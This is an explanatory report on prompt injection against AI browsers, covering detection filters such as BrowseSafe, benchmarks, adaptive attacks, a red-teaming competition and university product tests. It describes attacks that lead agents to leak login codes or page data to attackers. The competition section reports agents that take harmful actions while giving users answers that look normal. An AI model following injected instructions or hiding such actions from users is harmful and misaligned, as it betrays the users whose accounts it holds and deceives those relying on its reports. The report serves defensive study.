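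OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also compares prompt injection with scams, calling it a form of social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people into doing what an attacker wants. The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that a permanent problem can still be manageable. Nobody has eliminated phishing, but people still use email because filters and other precautions keep the losses tolerable.

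It holds less well for the person at risk. The target of a phishing email at least has a chance to be suspicious of it, while the user of an AI browser may never see the text that misleads the agent. People also differ in what fools them, but Atlas users largely depend on the same agent, so an attack that works on one of them has a good chance of working on many. On the other hand, sharing an agent lets OpenAI update it for everyone at once, which it can't do with people. An agent also faces no social consequences for abusing a user's logged-in browser, and Willison says those consequences are the only reason he would let a trusted friend use his.

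In October, Stuckey had drawn a different comparison, to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, and hoped that people would likewise learn to use the technology responsibly. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He observed that viruses have been better contained on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. If that history is a guide, restricting agents will help more than advising their users.

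OpenAI later closed Atlas but continued to offer browser agents, a change The Next Web (2026) called a reshuffle rather than a retreat. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*, OpenAI set the shutdown for 9 August 2026. The company moved Atlas's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and into a separate browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely.

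### Advice to organisations and individuals

Analysts at the research firm Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as TechNewsWorld reported in *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Prompt injection was only one of their reasons, and some of the others would remain even if it were solved. The others listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* include company data going to outside AI services, agents booking the wrong flights, and employees getting the browser to complete their cybersecurity training.

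Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI services behind each browser instead. A temporary ban still seems easy to defend for a bank or a hospital. It means losing some convenience, but the employer, unlike a private user, is responsible for other people's data.

Government agencies have mostly advised limiting what agents can do. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre two weeks before OpenAI's December post, warned against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also recommended a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a stranger's Reddit comment,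 an AI browser that followed this rule could do only what the stranger was allowed to do, which doesn't include opening the user's email. The rule would have stopped the August attack, but it would also rule out much of what people use these browsers for, since an agent that had read a stranger's email could no longer act in the user's inbox.

In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents in general, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does. By that standard,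 an AI browser is suitable for comparing fares but not for managing an inbox, even with the maker's safeguards switched on.

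## Perplexity's detection filters and tests of AI browsers, November 2025 to December 2026

Perplexity's published research concentrates on keeping malicious text away from the agent, while most of the official advice is about limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. In November 2025, a month after Brave's screenshot report, Zhang and colleagues released BrowseSafe, a filter for web content, along with the pages they had used to test it. Kyle Polley, the Perplexity security lead who had commented on the Trail of Bits audit, is a co-author.

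### Scanning pages before the agent reads them

BrowseSafe checks the text of a page on its way from the browser to the model:

1. Developers mark every tool that can return text from outsiders, including the tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files.
2. When the agent uses a marked tool, the system takes the raw text that came back. It ignores any AI-written summary, because the page may have influenced the summary.
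3. A detector, which is a language model trained for this job, labels the text as safe or malicious. The system splits long pages into chunks and checks them in parallel.
4. If the detector flags any chunk, the system withholds the whole page and gives the agent a notice instead. The notice leaves out the malicious text, in case repeating it misleads the agent too.

Zhang and colleagues intended the detector as one layer of a defence in which an attack must get past several imperfect safeguards. The detector can only label text, so an attacker who fools it still has to fool the agent.

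The researchers built 14,719 pages from the text of real websites and added attacks to some of them. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, so that a detector couldn't succeed by flagging anything hidden. On the 3,680 pages kept for testing, 97.8% of the pages BrowseSafe flagged were malicious (its precision), and it caught 84.1% of the malicious pages (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high, was 0.904. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one second.

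A recall of 84.1% means that about one attack in six went undetected. Across the more than 20 detectors in the study, attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to catch. Detectors were also better at finding commands hidden in a page's code than attacks written into its visible text. This is a weakness because an attacker who can write an ordinary-looking paragraph doesn't need to hide it. When the researchers tested BrowseSafe on attack placements they had left out of its training data, its F1 fell to 0.788.

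Zhang and colleagues excluded images altogether, so their results don't cover attacks like the one Brave had hidden in a screenshot.

### Injections from live websites

The obvious weakness of the 2025 benchmark was that the researchers had made up the attacks. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University published BrowseSafe++, a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair match except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't do well just by learning that certain kinds of pages, such as forums, are suspicious. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The others reuse injections from the 2025 benchmark.

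The researchers found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of 25 text patterns, then kept those that three language models mostly agreed were attacks. The collection therefore probably has too few of the attacks that all these tools miss, which may be the most dangerous. To protect people's privacy, the researchers rewrote the page around each injection but kept the injection's wording.

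They also trained two new detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The text detector reached an F1 of 98.29 out of 100 when reading a page's HTML, the code that defines its content and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model on that measure, reached 91.55. Perplexity's detector had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while GPT-6 Astra had only a written description of what to look for. The detector is also far cheaper to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages.

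The screenshot detector scored 93.32, which begins to fill the gap left in 2025. But the researchers kept a pair only if Claude Sonnet 5 could find the injection in every version of the page, including the screenshot, so the score may not apply to text as faint as Brave's.

### What a false-positive rate means in use

The new detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra. Half the test pages were clean and the new detector's overall accuracy was 98.30%, so its recall, the share of the other pages that it correctly flagged, was about 98%.

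Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages and 100 of them contain an injection. The new detector would miss about two of the 100 and flag 1.35% of the 99,900 clean pages. That is about 1,349 false alarms, so only one alarm in 15 would be real. GPT-6 Astra would miss three or four attacks and raise about 14,306 false alarms. The benchmark F1 scores don't reflect this problem because half the pages in the benchmark contain an attack. In this example, the new detector's F1 would be about 13 instead of 98.

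When the detector raises a false alarm, it withholds a page the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by putting the detector in front of an agent that read pages in Markdown, a simpler text format in which the detector makes more mistakes. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

One injected page in 1,000 is probably too high a rate for the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, most of the detector's alarms on 100,000 pages would be false even if it caught every injection. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because the search used known phrases and would have missed attacks worded differently. The data also came from public pages,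 not people's inboxes.

Site operators had written about 81% of these injections, often to obstruct or identify bots, and most weren't aimed at ordinary users. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 220 injections came from user contributions such as comments, the route Brave used in August 2025. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on such injections, the models complied in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its structure.

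The injections in BrowseSafe++ look more hostile. At least 10,000 of those from live websites were meant to cause an unauthorised action. However, Zhang and colleagues started from pages that had already looked suspicious, so their collection shows what attackers try but not how often a user would meet an attack.

### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

An agent would not need a separate filter if its own model could spot injections and ignore them. Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74.15% of those, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

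Among the newest models, GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.59% of pages, compared with 12.66% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 15.83% for its Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers counted any partial compliance, including a change of tone or format that only the injection had requested, so these figures aren't rates of theft. They had also told the agents not to pause for confirmation. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged and followed injections on 19.74% of pages, but in a stricter test that counted an attack only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against it just 2.05% of the time.

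The result still supports having a separate check. A model can often tell whether a page is malicious when that is its only task, but while carrying out a user's request it may not act on a threat it could have recognised.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the target behaved. Zhang and colleagues automated this for 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a closed test environment with invented private data. Each attack began with an unmodified injection. If it failed, one language model examined what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas works similarly.

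The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of tasks in which the attacker achieved its goal. The last column covers only goals that required the agent to change something rather than give the user a different answer.

| Agent's model | Injection as found | After up to 64 attempts | Goals that change something, after up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
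| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

GPT-5.5 had the best result against injections as found, yet nearly two thirds of the attacks eventually beat it.

These were sandboxed agents, not Comet itself, which may have other safeguards, such as asking the user before sending an email. The automated attacker also got detailed feedback on every failure. A real attacker would get less feedback, but could practise on their own copy of the browser. The test left out GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the study has no adaptive-attack results for its newest models.

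The new detector helped less against adaptive attacks than its F1 score implied. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent, the detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. But adaptive attacks succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 78.91% without the detector, and on 84.18% within 64 attempts, compared with 93.55% without it. The detector has some value because it makes an attacker work longer, but these results are close to what Willison had in mind when he called 99% a failing grade.

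Users might not notice these attacks either, because the agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector.

One alternative to better filters is to limit what a piece of text can lead the agent to do. Iqbal (2026) describes such a system in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. It shows the model one element of a page at a time, such as a button or a paragraph, and the surrounding software allows only the actions that element supports. A paragraph can't submit a form, for instance, so no wording in it can make the agent submit one. On 1,091 real web pages, 12.8% of attacks got through the system's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got through the system's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

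The restrictions disrupted 3.7% of tasks, which seems modest. But Iqbal considered only attacks within a single page and trusted whatever the site's own server sent, so the results don't show how the system would handle a Reddit comment that sends an agent to Gmail.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user didn't reveal it.

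Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was 3.13% for agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, the setting closest to an AI browser. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attack because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

The competition counted successes per attempt, while BrowseSafe++ counted tasks on which any of up to 64 attempts succeeded, so the competition's much lower rates aren't directly comparable. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 64 attempts would produce at least one success about 27% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of its 37 scenarios.

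The researchers also reran the 44 attacks in their collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. A single template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

### Tests of the browsers themselves

Sandbox tests can't show how a finished product behaves. The most systematic product test is Roesner and Kohlbrenner's University of Washington study of seven AI browsers. They presented it in April 2026, and it is the source of the July news reports that four of the seven browsers were vulnerable.

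Of the four browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed an attack only on Atlas, in agent mode. The attacker's page displayed part of another site in a frame, and the user asked for a summary of the page. The agent followed instructions on the page to include the other site's content in the summary and type it into a form, which was automatically submitted to the attacker. The researchers found that the agents in Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome could also read such frames, so the attack would be possible there if an injection succeeded. They didn't try to write sophisticated injections for those browsers.

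The attack needs a sensitive site that lets other pages display it in a frame and whose login still works there. A malicious advertisement can also use the attack to steal information, such as a user's email, from the page around it.

Agents with less access were safer. Firefox's assistant, for example, received only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restrictive, but the researchers published their test pages so that others can check the results.

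Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. That is a narrow reading of what counts as a flaw, given how often other researchers have supplied the missing injection. Perplexity hadn't replied when they wrote the paper and, according to the University of Washington, later declined the report too. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. Kohlbrenner concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

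Other product tests give less detail. Trail of Bits demonstrated working attacks in January 2026 but didn't name the browsers, because the companies had declined coordinated disclosure. In June LayerX reported that all six AI browsing tools it had tested leaked data, though this result doesn't show how often attacks succeed. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9*, the research, known as BioShocking, showed that malicious web content could get agents with access to logged-in accounts to expose credentials.

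Brave retested Opera's and Mozilla's fixes, which makes them better evidence of improvement than a company's own assurance, but they repaired only particular flaws. The University of Washington says there is no clear way to solve the problems its researchers found while keeping all of the browsers' capabilities.

Atlas has closed since these tests, and 9to5Mac warned that it would receive no more security updates. OpenAI says the ChatGPT desktop app that replaced it supports agent work with multiple tabs, logins and downloads. Atlas's agent couldn't download files, so the new app needs tests of its own. Iqbal still listed Comet among current agentic browsers in October 2026.

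### Evidence of harm to users

None of these studies identifies a user who lost money or data to an attack on an AI browser. Iqbal writes that such attacks are "already manifesting in practice" and cites the leak of login codes through Reddit as an example, but that was Brave's proof of concept and had no real victim. BrowseSafe++ shows that a deployed agent read thousands of pages containing real injections, but not what the agent did next.

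No victims are known even though attackers have had more than a year to try, which is somewhat reassuring. This would be stronger evidence of safety if victims could easily tell they had been attacked, but in the competition, participants repeatedly got agents to do something harmful and then give the user an answer that looked normal.
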